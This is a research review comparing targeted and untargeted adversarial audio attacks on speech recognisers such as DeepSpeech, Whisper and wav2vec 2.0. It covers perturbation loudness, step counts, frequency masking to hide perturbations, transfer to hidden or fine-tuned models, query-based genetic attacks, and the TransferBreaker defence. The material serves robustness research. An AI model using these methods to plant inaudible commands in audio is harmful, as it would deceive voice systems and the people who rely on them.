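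The 66% for the LSTM encoder-decoder may depend just as much on the circumstances. Lingvo is also an LSTM encoder-decoder, and when Qin and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on it for comparison, the attack succeeded on all 100 recordings. They report no SNR, so their perturbations may have been louder, but the failures in the table clearly don't extend to every LSTM encoder-decoder. The advantage of encoder-decoder models over CTC also doesn't hold for every kind of attack. Lu and colleagues found that encoder-decoder models were the easiest to attack with universal perturbations and CTC models the hardest.

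Researchers estimate how much harder targeted attacks are by comparing the smallest perturbations that targeted and untargeted searches find. The estimate can be too low if the untargeted search is weak, or too high if the targeted search is weak. Olivier and Raj recommend testing every new recogniser with several attacks and every new attack on several recognisers.

### Recognisers built on language models

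Many recent recognisers use a large language model as the decoder. An encoder turns the recording into a form that the language model can process like text, and the model then writes the transcript token by token. An attacker can score a target with cross-entropy, as with Whisper. No study published by early October 2026 appears to report how often a targeted attack makes such a recogniser output the exact target transcript.

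The closest available results don't answer that question. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked two recognisers of this kind, Qwen3-ASR and VibeVoice-ASR, with perturbations computed on other models. On one set of English recordings the WER rose from about 2% to 27% and 64%, but the attack was untargeted and they measured errors only against the true text. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* includes targeted attacks, but they aim to make voice assistants act on a command, which an assistant can do without producing any particular transcript. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) also attacks general audio models, steering their output through the encoder's internal representation. *GhostPrefix* forces complete, fixed transcripts, but on encoder-decoder and CTC recognisers.

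Some speech systems with language models also obstruct the gradient, because they round the encoder's output to the nearest entry in a fixed list of sound units before passing it to the language model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rounded output stays constant under small changes and then jumps, as a transcript does. They avoid this problem by attacking the representation before the rounding. That suits an untargeted attack, because almost any large shift will garble the text, but a targeted attacker would also have to know which representation leads to the chosen sentence.

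## The cost in perturbation size and computation

An attacker who has a recogniser's weights and a suitable loss function can usually make the recogniser output a chosen transcript if the perturbation can be loud and the search can run for thousands of steps. The loudness required depends first on the chosen transcript.

### Cheap and expensive targets

In 2018 Carlini and Wagner tried several kinds of target on DeepSpeech. The table gives the mean relative peak level of the perturbations they found, except for silence, where they give only an upper limit. The last column shows the perturbation's largest sample value for a recording that peaks at 10,000.

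| Attack | Relative peak level | Largest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 56 |
| Speech to a phrase, refined for greedy decoding | −38 dB | 126 |
| Speech to a phrase, CTC loss only | −31 dB | 282 |
| Music to a phrase | −20 dB | 1,000 |
| Speech to 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 1,259 |

Silence is an easy target because the attacker doesn't have to create any sounds. "Please lock the front door" has 26 symbols and a three-second recording has 150 frames, so most frames already give a blank or repeat a letter. The perturbation only has to weaken the remaining letters until a blank or a space is the most likely symbol in every frame. Carlini and Wagner accepted any mixture of blanks and spaces, so $2^{150}$ alignments count as success.

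An empty transcript is missing every word, so its WER is 100% and the attack is a complete denial of service. The first two rows therefore compare the targeted and untargeted goals on one recogniser, with the same measure of loudness and similar frame-by-frame losses. Forcing the chosen phrase takes a perturbation at least 7 dB louder, with a peak at least 2.2 times as high. The real gap may be wider, because a quieter perturbation could be enough to produce some garbled transcript instead of an empty one.

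A looser goal seems to help even among attacks that suppress text. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that settling for partial suppression of Whisper's output, instead of complete suppression, changed how audible the attack was. (The abstract says that this can "decrease the imperceptibility", presumably a slip for the opposite.)

Longer target phrases require only slightly larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner estimate that each extra character adds about 0.1 dB. At that rate, ten more characters raise the perturbation's peak by 12%, and about 60 more characters double it.

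A longer original recording makes the attack easier. Carlini and Wagner attribute this partly to the small perturbation needed to silence sounds. For example, an attacker can turn "please lock the front door" into "lock the door" by silencing two words. A longer recording contains more sounds, so some subsequence of them is more likely to nearly match the target, whereas a short recording forces the attacker to create new ones. They thought this advantage roughly offsets the added difficulty of a longer target phrase, but could not confirm this statistically.

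A long recording also gives the attacker more samples to change. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a study of classifiers, found that both untargeted and targeted attacks needed less distortion as the number of input values grew. Nobody seems to have separated this effect from the effect of how many reusable sounds the speech contains.

Music has no speech sounds to reuse, so the attacker has to create the whole phrase. Carlini and Wagner used five-second clips of classical music and ran the search for 20,000 steps, four times their usual limit. The resulting distortion peaks 3.5 times as high as the −31 dB distortion for speech, though they call it "slightly larger".

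The most expensive target fills every frame with a new character. For DeepSpeech that means 50 characters a second, the theoretical maximum. Such a text has only one alignment, so the attacker can't shift a letter to a more convenient moment. (A word like "door" is impossible at this rate, since the decoder would merge the two o's.)

The length of the target text accounts for part of the increase in perturbation size. A three-second recording would have to contain 150 characters instead of, say, 27, and 123 extra characters at 0.1 dB each add about 12 dB. The measured difference from the refined phrase attack is 20 dB. If the rate per character holds up to 150 characters, the lost freedom in timing may explain much of the remaining 8 dB.

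### Both attacks on Whisper

The closest direct comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks is still Olivier and Raj's 2022 study of Whisper. They ran untargeted PGD at fixed SNRs on 75 LibriSpeech recordings and a targeted attack on 17. The targeted attack was a modified Carlini-Wagner attack that put extra weight on the first token, and the target was always the same five-word sentence.

| Whisper model | Parameters (millions) | Untargeted WER at 40 dB | Untargeted WER at 35 dB | Exact match with the target | Mean SNR of the targeted attack |
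|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, English-only | 39 | 87.8% | 99.0% | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB |
| Base, English-only | 74 | 81.7% | 92.8% | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB |
| Small, English-only | 244 | 53.9% | 67.2% | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB |
| Medium, English-only | 769 | 39.3% | 52.9% | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB |
| Tiny, multilingual | 39 | 96.1% | 103% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| Base, multilingual | 74 | 80.4% | 90.3% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
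| Small, multilingual | 244 | 61.5% | 75.4% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| Medium, multilingual | 769 | 38.9% | 49.5% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| Large, multilingual | 1,550 | 34.1% | 45.3% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

On the English-only models, the untargeted columns understate the damage that perturbations at about 40 dB can do, so the targeted attack looks as if it needs no larger a perturbation than the untargeted one. On the medium model, the targeted attack produced the exact target sentence for 13 of 17 recordings at an average of 40.5 dB, while untargeted PGD at 40 dB made only 39% of words wrong. Those 13 transcripts also have a WER of about 100% against the true text, so an ideal untargeted attack at about 40 dB should average a WER of at least 76%. PGD therefore missed more damaging perturbations, as it did on the LibriSpeech Transformer.

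Targeted perturbations quieter than those reported could well exist for these models. Olivier and Raj began with a cap on the perturbation of each sample that corresponds to an SNR of about 15 dB. Each time the model output the target, they multiplied the cap by 0.7, which lowered it by 3.1 dB, up to a limit of eight cuts. Eight cuts raise the SNR to about 40 dB for a typical recording, and to 45 dB at most by their account. The English-only models all ended near 40 dB, so the search may have stopped because it had used up its cuts.

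The larger multilingual models ended far from that limit. The large one averaged 26.6 dB, or about four cuts. The two medium models have the same size and react almost identically to untargeted PGD, but the multilingual one needed a targeted perturbation 11 dB louder, or 3.5 times the amplitude. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help a model resist targeted attacks. It may also be that 2,000 steps were too few for these models, and a longer search might have made the perturbations quieter.

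The large model gives the clearest comparison between the perturbation needed for partial denial of service and that needed for an exact sentence. Untargeted PGD reached a WER of 45% at 35 dB, and Olivier and Raj consider captions useless at about that error rate. Producing the chosen sentence took a perturbation 8.4 dB louder, or 2.6 times the amplitude. They describe perturbations at 35 to 40 dB as near-imperceptible. The untargeted perturbation is at the edge of that range, and the average targeted one is well outside it.

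These comparisons are rough because an average WER and a count of exact matches measure different things, and with 17 recordings even the difference between 9 and 14 successes could be chance. The average SNRs for the two largest multilingual models also conflict with Olivier and Raj's 30 dB rule for success. Enforcing that rule would have lowered those models' success counts and raised their average SNRs.

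### Steps and hours

Olivier and Raj's untargeted attack on Whisper medium took 2 minutes for a typical recording on an A100 GPU, and their targeted attack took about 25. Nearly all of the extra time came from the number of steps, which was 200 for the untargeted attack and 2,000 for the targeted one. The time per step was similar, at 0.6 seconds for the untargeted attack and 0.75 for the targeted one, because each step runs the recording through the model and the gradient back to the audio, whatever text the loss refers to. At these rates, 75 untargeted attacks take two and a half hours and 17 targeted ones take about seven, which helps to explain the small targeted sample.

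In 2018 Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour per recording to run up to 5,000 steps on a 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Attacking ten recordings at once cut this to a few minutes each, but they then had to fine-tune each perturbation separately. The 20,000 steps for music would take about four hours at the original rate.

Recent targeted attacks still take almost as many steps as earlier ones. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) ran targeted attacks for 4,000 steps per recording against four recogniser designs, including Whisper.

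| Attack | Steps | Time per recording |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, DeepSpeech2 (2021) | 50 | – |
| Untargeted, Whisper medium (2022) | 200 | 2 minutes |
| Targeted, Whisper medium (2022) | 2,000 | about 25 minutes |
| Targeted, four designs (2026) | 4,000 | – |
| Targeted, DeepSpeech (2018) | up to 5,000 | about an hour |
| Targeted with masking, Lingvo (2019) | 1,000, then 4,000 | – |
| Targeted from music, DeepSpeech (2018) | 20,000 | – |

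The step counts exaggerate the difference between the two goals, because the targeted searches continue after they first succeed. They find a perturbation that yields the target sentence, then spend many more steps making it quieter. Untargeted PGD has no such second stage. An attacker who doesn't mind a louder perturbation can stop at the first success, but neither Carlini and Wagner nor Olivier and Raj report how many steps that usually took.

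In experiments by Pizarro and colleagues on German recordings, a 4,000-step attack reached every target on three CTC recognisers at a segmental SNR of 19 to 20 dB. (Segmental SNR is generally lower than ordinary SNR.) Another test used only 1,000 steps and required each perturbation to work at three numerical precisions of the model at once. It again reached every target, at 17.4 to 18.8 dB. So 1,000 steps were enough even under a harder condition, and the longer search gained an estimated 1 to 2.4 dB. The shorter attack saved less computation than the step counts suggest, because each of its steps ran the model three times.

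A few hundred steps may be too few if the perturbation also has to stay small. In Joshi and colleagues' 2022 hybrid-recogniser experiment, 500 steps under a fixed limit on perturbation size still left about two in five target words wrong. Untargeted attacks have done serious damage in 50 to 500 steps. Producing a target transcript seems to take several times as many steps as garbling the text, and shrinking the perturbation accounts for much of the rest of the tenfold or larger difference.

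Neither attack can be computed fast enough for use on live speech. *DUAP* (2026), a study of universal perturbations, cites the large amount of computation per recording as a limit on real-time use. An attacker who uploads a file can wait, so the difference between 2 and 25 minutes matters only if they have many files to prepare.

### Hiding the perturbation under the speech

A quiet perturbation can still be audible. In 2019, Qin and colleagues addressed this with frequency masking, an effect in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible.

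They divided the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second each, and measured how loud the speech was at every frequency. From the strongest peaks they calculated a masking threshold, $\theta_x(k)$, for each frequency $k$. An added sound below the threshold should be inaudible. With $p_\delta(k)$ for the level of the perturbation at that frequency, on the same decibel scale, and $K$ for the number of frequencies, the penalty for a window is

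$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose the perturbation is at 46 dB at one frequency, where the threshold is 40 dB, and at 20 dB at another, where the threshold is 45 dB. The first frequency adds 6 to the penalty and the second adds nothing. At the second frequency, the perturbation can rise by 25 dB, to almost 18 times its amplitude, before the penalty increases. If producing the target takes more energy, the optimiser will therefore add it where the speech is loud.

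Qin and colleagues had trouble when they applied this penalty to a perturbation of unrestricted size. Pushing a large perturbation below the threshold while also fooling the recogniser was too hard. So they first found a fairly small perturbation that worked, in the way Carlini and Wagner had, and only then minimised

$$L(f(x+\delta), t) + \beta\, \ell_\theta$$

In this second stage, they dropped the cap on individual samples. They started the weight $\beta$ at a low value such as 0.05, then raised it every 20 steps if the recogniser still produced the target and lowered it every 50 steps if it didn't.

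To find out what people heard, they recruited 80 listeners online and had each compare 20 sounds or pairs of sounds over headphones. They excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. The listeners judged clean recordings, the masked versions, and versions made with the Carlini-Wagner attack for the same targets:

| Response | Clean recording | Carlini-Wagner attack | Attack with masking |
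|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Judged a pair with the clean recording identical | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Picked the clean recording of a pair as more natural | – | 82% | 66% |

The first row matters most for an attack on an uploaded file, because a listener would have no original to compare it with. In that row, the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. When listeners also had the clean recording, they picked it 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so masking didn't hide the perturbation completely.

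Masking makes a perturbation less audible without necessarily reducing its energy, so it may not improve the SNR. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, measured both effects on DeepSpeech. They altered 100 recordings so that DeepSpeech would transcribe each as "open the door", with and without a penalty based on masking, and succeeded every time. They rated the sound with PESQ, an automatic score of speech quality that runs from 0.5 to 4.5.

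| Attack | SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| Without masking | 27.9 dB | 3.3 |
| With masking | 24.1 dB | 4.0 |

The masked perturbation had 2.4 times the energy of the unmasked one but sounded better. Szurley and Kolter explain that without masking, the attack can spread thinly over all frequencies, keeping total energy low but leaving some of it audible. The masked attack concentrates more energy in fewer places. Giving the penalty more weight brought the PESQ score close to its maximum, but too much weight constrained the attack so tightly that the transcripts began to contain errors.

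The 2026 experiments by Pizarro and colleagues show the same independence on newer models. They attacked 100 LibriSpeech recordings, each with its own target sentence, on three versions of every recogniser, trained at different numerical precisions. The success rates in the table apply to both attacks:

| Recogniser | Exact match with the target | Segmental SNR, Carlini-Wagner | Segmental SNR, with masking |
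|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 100% | 17.5 to 18.5 dB | 18.8 to 19.9 dB |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 99% to 100% | 13.3 to 17.2 dB | 13.9 to 17.8 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 28.3 to 28.4 dB | 24.2 to 25.0 dB |
| Whisper | 92% to 100% | 26.3 to 31.9 dB | 23.7 to 33.2 dB |

With masking, the SNR rose by up to 1.4 dB on some models and fell by up to 4.2 dB on others.

Segmental SNR averages the decibel values of short frames, so pauses lower it. If half of a recording is speech 40 dB above the perturbation and the other half is a pause at the same level as the perturbation, the segmental SNR is 20 dB, but the ordinary SNR is 37 dB. These figures therefore aren't comparable with the 2022 figures for Whisper.

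Masking is optional for both targeted and untargeted attackers. The masking penalty does not depend on having a target, so an untargeted attacker could add it to the loss on the true text. In the 2019 attack on Lingvo, masking took up 4,000 of the 5,000 steps, which were needed to hide the perturbation rather than to produce the chosen sentence.

### Are targeted perturbations only "slightly larger"?

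*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* made this claim in 2021, but its own measurements don't support it. On an undefended DeepSpeech2, untargeted PGD reached a WER of 100% at an SNR of 25 dB. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack produced its chosen sentences at an average of 27 dB, so its perturbations were quieter.

Untargeted attacks can't require larger perturbations than targeted ones, because the targeted perturbations also raised the word error rate against the true text to 100%. Complete denial of service was therefore possible at 27 dB, and 25 dB is only the level at which a short untargeted search succeeded completely.

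The gap varies across the other measurements. On DeepSpeech, producing a chosen phrase took a perturbation at least 7 dB louder than making the model output silence. On Whisper large, producing an exact sentence took one 8.4 dB louder than reaching a WER of 45%. On the English-only Whisper models, PGD was too weak to reveal any gap. "Slightly larger" is a fair description for some models if the untargeted attacker wants to destroy the whole transcript, but it understates the gap on Whisper large if ruining half the words is enough.

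Stronger untargeted attacks have since appeared, but they don't settle the matter. In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues attacked Whisper medium, Whisper large-v3-turbo, a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and MMS, another multilingual recogniser, with direct access to each. They used Polish, Portuguese and Arabic recordings and kept the SNR at 27 dB or above. The WER was 13% to 38% on clean speech and 102% to 171% under attack, so every model lost essentially the whole transcript in every language.

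For Whisper medium, this can be compared with the 2022 result, in which the targeted attack produced its target sentence on 11 of 17 English recordings at an average of 29.5 dB. Complete denial of service and an exact sentence were thus both possible at just under 30 dB, although the languages differ and English is probably harder to garble. To measure the gap properly, a study would have to run both attacks on the same recordings for the same number of steps, and let the untargeted search shrink its perturbation too. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here did that.

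## Attacks on models whose weights are hidden

The attacks compared so far compute gradients, which requires the model's weights. Many recognisers run on their owners' servers and return only text. To attack one of these, an attacker can compute a perturbation on another model, the proxy, and hope that it transfers to the hidden model. The attacker can also send many altered recordings to the hidden model and learn from the transcripts it returns. Both methods work much better for garbling a transcript than for producing a chosen one.

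### What the two models must have in common

A recogniser learns to rely on many patterns in the audio, called features. Some features help it predict the text even though they mean nothing to a listener and change under a faint perturbation. Olivier and colleagues adopted the explanation from image research that a perturbation works by changing such features, and transfers if the second model relies on the same ones.

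Suppose a perturbation changes ten features of the proxy, and the hidden model uses each of them with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A target that needs all ten then transfers with probability

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

If a change in any one of the ten is enough to cause an error, the probability of an error is

$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999$$

Increasing the overlap from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the first probability to 0.35 and leaves the second close to 1. The calculation is simplified, because real features are not independent and it takes more than one error to make a transcript useless. Still, it shows how two models can have enough in common for an untargeted attack but far too little for a targeted one.

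### A quarter of a million failed transfers

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues also ran a transfer experiment. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on them with 11 targets, such as "open the door" and "order me some candy". This produced 17,243 adversarial recordings, some with a quiet perturbation and some with a deliberately loud one.

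Abdullah and colleagues passed each recording to eight models trained from other seeds and to one trained from the same seed. None of the nine produced the target, even among its ten most likely transcripts. To check whether the Carlini-Wagner attack was the cause, they repeated the test with another 239,968 recordings generated with PGD, and none of those transferred either.

The failure on the model with the same seed is surprising, since two identical training runs should give identical models. Abdullah and colleagues attribute it to the graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run. Over two days of training, these variations led to models with different boundaries between transcripts.

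In this experiment, a transfer counted as successful only when the other model's transcript matched the attacker's text exactly. The results therefore don't show whether the same recordings garbled the other models' transcripts, which is all an untargeted attacker would want.

In a second experiment, Abdullah and colleagues used much closer targets. The targets for each recording were the transcripts that the model ranked second and third most likely. If the speaker says "Mary had a little lamb", the second-ranked transcript might be "Mary belittled a lamb".

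| Target | Transfer with a quiet perturbation | Transfer with a loud perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% | 31% |
| Unrelated command | 0% | 0% |

Targeted transfer between these models was thus possible, but only to transcripts that the recording already almost produced.

*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) identified six factors that affect whether targeted attacks transfer between models: input type, output type, vocabulary size, output sequence length, the use of recurrent networks, and the use of MFCCs (hand-designed frequency features that many older recognisers compute as input to the neural network). Newer recognisers often use neither recurrent networks nor MFCCs. Models such as wav2vec 2.0 take in the raw waveform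 and use a Transformer, so a result for DeepSpeech may not hold for them.

### Commands hidden in songs

In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), Chen, Zhang and colleagues disputed the conclusion that targeted attacks almost never transfer. They suspected that the perturbations in the 2020 experiment were too specific to the model that produced them, in which case a more robust perturbation should transfer.

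They also attacked DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method, but optimised the perturbation to keep working under added noise and restricted it to a band of frequencies. Each attack started from a two-second clip of a song. They chose ten everyday commands as targets and saved 150 versions of the audio for each as the search went on. Five of the commands transferred to at least one other system. The table gives the number of saved versions that worked on each system:

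| Command | DeepSpeech 0.1 (the proxy) | DeepSpeech 0.2 | A commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

For the other five commands, only fragments came through, such as "one one" from "call nine one one".

Chen and colleagues scored their attack generously, counting a success if the command appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or the service's five most likely. A user normally gets only the first. The saved versions of a command also came from one search on one clip, so 140 successes out of 141 are little more evidence than one success would be.

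The perturbations were also loud. The SNR was about 4 to 12 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude was between a quarter and two thirds of the song's. At the 30 dB that Olivier and colleagues used a year later, a perturbation has about 3% of the original audio's amplitude.

Chen and colleagues identified the timing of the words as another possible obstacle. In an extreme case, a recogniser could detect all the letters of "weather" within 120 milliseconds of audio, much less time than anyone needs to say the word. Such audio is unlike normal speech, so another recogniser is unlikely to transcribe it as "weather". The two-second clips transferred better than clips of other lengths, and the timing in short clips was closer to that of synthetic speech.

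The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. A quiet perturbation may depend on quirks of one model, while one at 4 to 12 dB can include sounds that resemble the command, which any good recogniser might pick up. That could be why "turn off the light" worked on a commercial service but not on the next version of DeepSpeech. Chen and colleagues showed that targeted transfer is possible for some short commands, but with perturbations far louder than those Carlini and Wagner needed with direct access to the model.

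### One set of recordings, scored for both goals

The most useful comparison of the two goals under transfer is the 2022 study by Olivier and colleagues, because it scored the same recordings for both. They took 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds and gave each a target sentence of similar length. They then designed the attack for transfer in several ways:

- It lowered the sum of the losses on two proxies, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn from unlabelled speech by different methods.
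- It ran for 10,000 steps and kept the version that scored best on a third model, Data2Vec, to avoid fitting the two proxies too closely.
- It switched off a random tenth or so of the proxies' units at each step, a technique called dropout. In the example they plot, leaving this out made the search on the proxy faster but the loss on other models much worse.
- It kept the perturbation's limit fixed, at an average SNR of 30 dB, where Carlini and Wagner would have lowered it after each success.

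The recordings were tested on 12 other recognisers. The targeted score is 100% minus the word error rate (WER) against the target text, and the untargeted score is the WER against the true text. Both scores are limited to between 0% and 100%.

| Recogniser | Speech used for self-supervised pretraining | Targeted score | Untargeted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | audiobooks | 80.9% | 100% |
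| Data2Vec Large | audiobooks | 66.0% | 100% |
| Three wav2vec 2.0 models and UniSpeech-SAT | audiobooks | 50% to 56% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | audiobooks and other sources | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| M-CTC (multilingual) | none | 7.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | none | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| Transformer | none | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| CRDNN (partly recurrent) | none | 5.9% | 86.4% |

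On the eight models with self-supervised pretraining, the perturbations destroyed the whole transcript every time, whether or not the target came through. On the four without it, they still ruined most of the words, but almost nothing of the target appeared. (M-CTC gets about 22% of words wrong on clean LibriSpeech recordings, so the attack accounts for less of its score than of the others'.)

The targeted score gives partial credit, so 80.9% means that about one word in five was still wrong, not that four in five attacks succeeded. If word errors were independent, a model with a score of 81% would transcribe an eight-word target perfectly about 18% of the time, and a model with a score of 50% about 0.4% of the time. Errors usually cluster, which would raise these rates, but Olivier and colleagues don't report exact matches.

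The recognisers' language models also contribute to the attack's success by correcting mistakes it leaves. HuBERT XLarge's targeted score was 63.9% without a language model.

Even the 6% to 7.5% on the last four models probably overstates the transfer, because two unrelated sentences can share a word such as "the". Olivier and colleagues repeated the test at 22 dB, with perturbations of 2.5 times the amplitude. The targeted scores on these four models fell to between 1.2% and 3.5%. On the pretrained models, where the target had already begun to transfer, the median score rose by about 10 points, and HuBERT XLarge reached 95.5%.

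### Why pretraining makes targets transfer

The 12 recognisers differ in many ways besides pretraining, so Olivier and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with wav2vec 2.0 alone. They trained two versions from scratch, without self-supervised pretraining, and attacked every model with perturbations made on each of the others. Each attack used one proxy and 1,000 steps. They scored the results by character, a measure on which two unrelated sentences already score 15% to 20%.

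| Proxy | Hidden model | Targeted score by character |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained separately | 25% to 47% |
| Pretrained | Trained from scratch | 7% to 11% |
| Trained from scratch | Pretrained | 2% to 4% |
| Trained from scratch | Trained from scratch | 19% to 23% |

(The first two rows cover only proxies fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech. Proxies with ten hours or less were much weaker.)

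Only the first row is clearly above chance, so the target transfers only if both models have had the pretraining. Accuracy alone doesn't explain this. The models trained from scratch made more errors on clean speech, with WERs of 9% and 11%. But an existing pretrained model, fine-tuned on only ten hours of transcribed speech, also had a WER of 11%, and perturbations from two separately pretrained proxies still scored 43% on it.

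The same attacks that got 43% of the characters right scored zero when measured by word. Self-supervised pretraining makes some targeted transfer possible, but the attack needed two proxy models and a much longer search to get most of the words right.

Olivier and colleagues suggest that this happens because self-supervised pretraining gives models more features in common. Speech contains a lot of redundant information, and a model that learns only to transcribe needs just a fraction of it. Two such models may use different fractions, even when they have the same design. During self-supervised pretraining, a model has to predict missing parts of the audio from the rest, which requires it to learn almost everything about the signal. Olivier and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. It fits the table, but they did not measure how much the models' features overlap.

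### Testing the role of the target

Olivier and colleagues call an attack "very targeted" when it has to produce one particular output out of an enormous number of possibilities, such as a chosen sentence. They proposed that the more precisely an attack specifies the output, the more features it depends on and the less it transfers to other models. They tested this by attacking an image classifier with a demanding target and a speech recogniser with an easy one.

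The image experiment used classifiers trained on CIFAR10, which rank ten labels by probability. An ordinary targeted attack sets only the top label. The more demanding versions set the top $k$ labels in order, such as "car", then "bird", then "frog". Olivier and colleagues made the perturbations on one network and tested them on a larger one, with 256 images for each $k$ from 1 to 10. The score was the share of the $k$ positions that held the target label.

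On the proxy, the score stayed above 95% for every $k$. On the second network, it began above 30% for $k = 1$ and fell towards 10%, the level of random guessing. The attack thus stopped transferring as more of the output was specified, though direct access was still enough to meet the target. However, the number of optimisation steps also grew with $k$, from 1,000 to 10,000, so the longer searches may have reduced transfer by fitting the perturbations more closely to the proxy.

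The test of the easy speech target used five small Conformers, which combine a Transformer with convolutional layers. The models shared a design and training data but were trained with different random seeds. The attack tried to put the word "But" in front of the correct transcript, and it counted as successful if "But" was the first word, whatever followed. At an SNR of 30 dB, this worked on 96% to 100% of recordings when the attacker had the model's weights. When the attack was built on one model and tried on another, it worked on an average of 18% of recordings across the 20 pairs, with a range from 11% to 28%.

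Olivier and colleagues compare the 18% with the complete failure of full-sentence targets in the 2020 DeepSpeech experiment, but the comparison is loose because the models were different. The earlier test with second and third choices is better evidence for the same idea, because it kept the DeepSpeech models and changed the target. The transfer rate in that test rose from 0% to as much as 40% as the target got closer to the original.

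Even so, 18% is low for a single added word. A targeted attacker who can't see the weights would fail about four times in five at a task that would almost certainly succeed with access to them.

### Fine-tuned copies of public models

Many organisations don't train a recogniser from scratch. They fine-tune a public model on their own recordings and keep the result private. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues named this as a likely exception to their negative result, because fine-tuning may not move a model's boundaries very far. They had in mind an earlier attack that transferred from the open-source toolkit Kaldi to a commercial recogniser, which they suspected was a fine-tuned version of Kaldi's model.

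Nafez and colleagues measured this exposure for untargeted attacks in 2026. They fine-tuned four public models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, and computed the perturbations using only the public versions, at an SNR of at least 27 dB. The perturbations raised the fine-tuned models' average WER across all models and languages from 16.4% to 92.6%. WER under attack ranged from 68% for a Whisper model fine-tuned on Polish to 110% for another fine-tuned on Arabic. They report that the weakness remained after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of data.

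Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret therefore gave little protection against denial of service. Nafez and colleagues didn't try to force a chosen sentence, so how well such an attack would transfer to a fine-tuned copy is unknown. Their perturbations can also produce a fluent wrong sentence that the attacker didn't choose. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late was transcribed as a credit line for volunteer subtitlers, followed by thanks for watching. When the audio no longer guides Whisper's decoder, the decoder can produce text that was common in its training data.

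The proposed protection, TransferBreaker, changes fine-tuning by having the owner add perturbed recordings to the training data. Some perturbations are computed on the public model and others from a mixture of the public and private models' gradients. An added penalty keeps the private model's internal representation of a perturbed recording close to the public model's representation of the clean one. TransferBreaker cut the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, while ordinary adversarial training, which uses only perturbations computed on the model being trained, left it at 42.8%. Accuracy on clean speech fell slightly, with the WER rising from 16.4% to 18.9%.

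An attacker who knows about the defence can fine-tune a copy with the same method and use that as the proxy. Nafez and colleagues tested several such attackers against defended versions of Whisper medium:

| What the attacker has | WER, Polish | WER, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | 24.2% | 21.7% |
| A defended copy trained on other data | 44.1% | 44.7% |
| A defended copy trained on the same data with another seed | 48.6% | 49.1% |
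| The private weights | 57.5% | 58.3% |

An attack built on a copy that differed only in its seed came within about nine points of one built with full access. In the DeepSpeech experiment, such copies had been useless for reaching a distant target. The two experiments had different goals, but Nafez and colleagues' copies also both started from the same pretrained Whisper, whereas the DeepSpeech models all started from random weights, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the goals alone.

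Untargeted attacks do not always transfer to hidden models either. Olivier and Raj's attack on wav2vec 2.0's internal representation ruined the output of recognisers fine-tuned from that model but barely affected a larger one that was pretrained separately. When Zhang and colleagues used other models to attack two recognisers in 2026, one still got most words right. Untargeted attacks work best when the proxy is closely related to the hidden model.

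### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker without a suitable proxy can query the hidden model. The attack that deletes weak frequencies needs at most 15 queries because it adjusts only one number, the threshold, whereas a perturbation of a three-second recording has 48,000 numbers to adjust.

If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient. They change one sample slightly and query the service again to see how much the target's probability changes. Doing this for every sample takes 48,000 queries for a single gradient, and a search of 1,000 steps would take 48 million. Testing random combinations of samples takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate.

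If the service returns only the transcript, even this fails, because almost all tiny changes leave the text as it was. The attacker can instead use a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient:

1. Create a group of random perturbations.
2. Query the recogniser with each one and give it a fitness score. As Chen and colleagues note, this score plays the part that the loss plays in a gradient attack.
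3. Keep the perturbations with the best scores and combine parts of them into new ones.
4. Make small random changes to the new perturbations, called mutations, and return to the second step.

For an untargeted attack, the fitness can be the word error rate against the true text, and almost any mutation that alters a word raises it. For a targeted attack, the fitness could be the number of characters that match the target, and a mutation raises it only if it turns a wrong character into the one the target has in that position.

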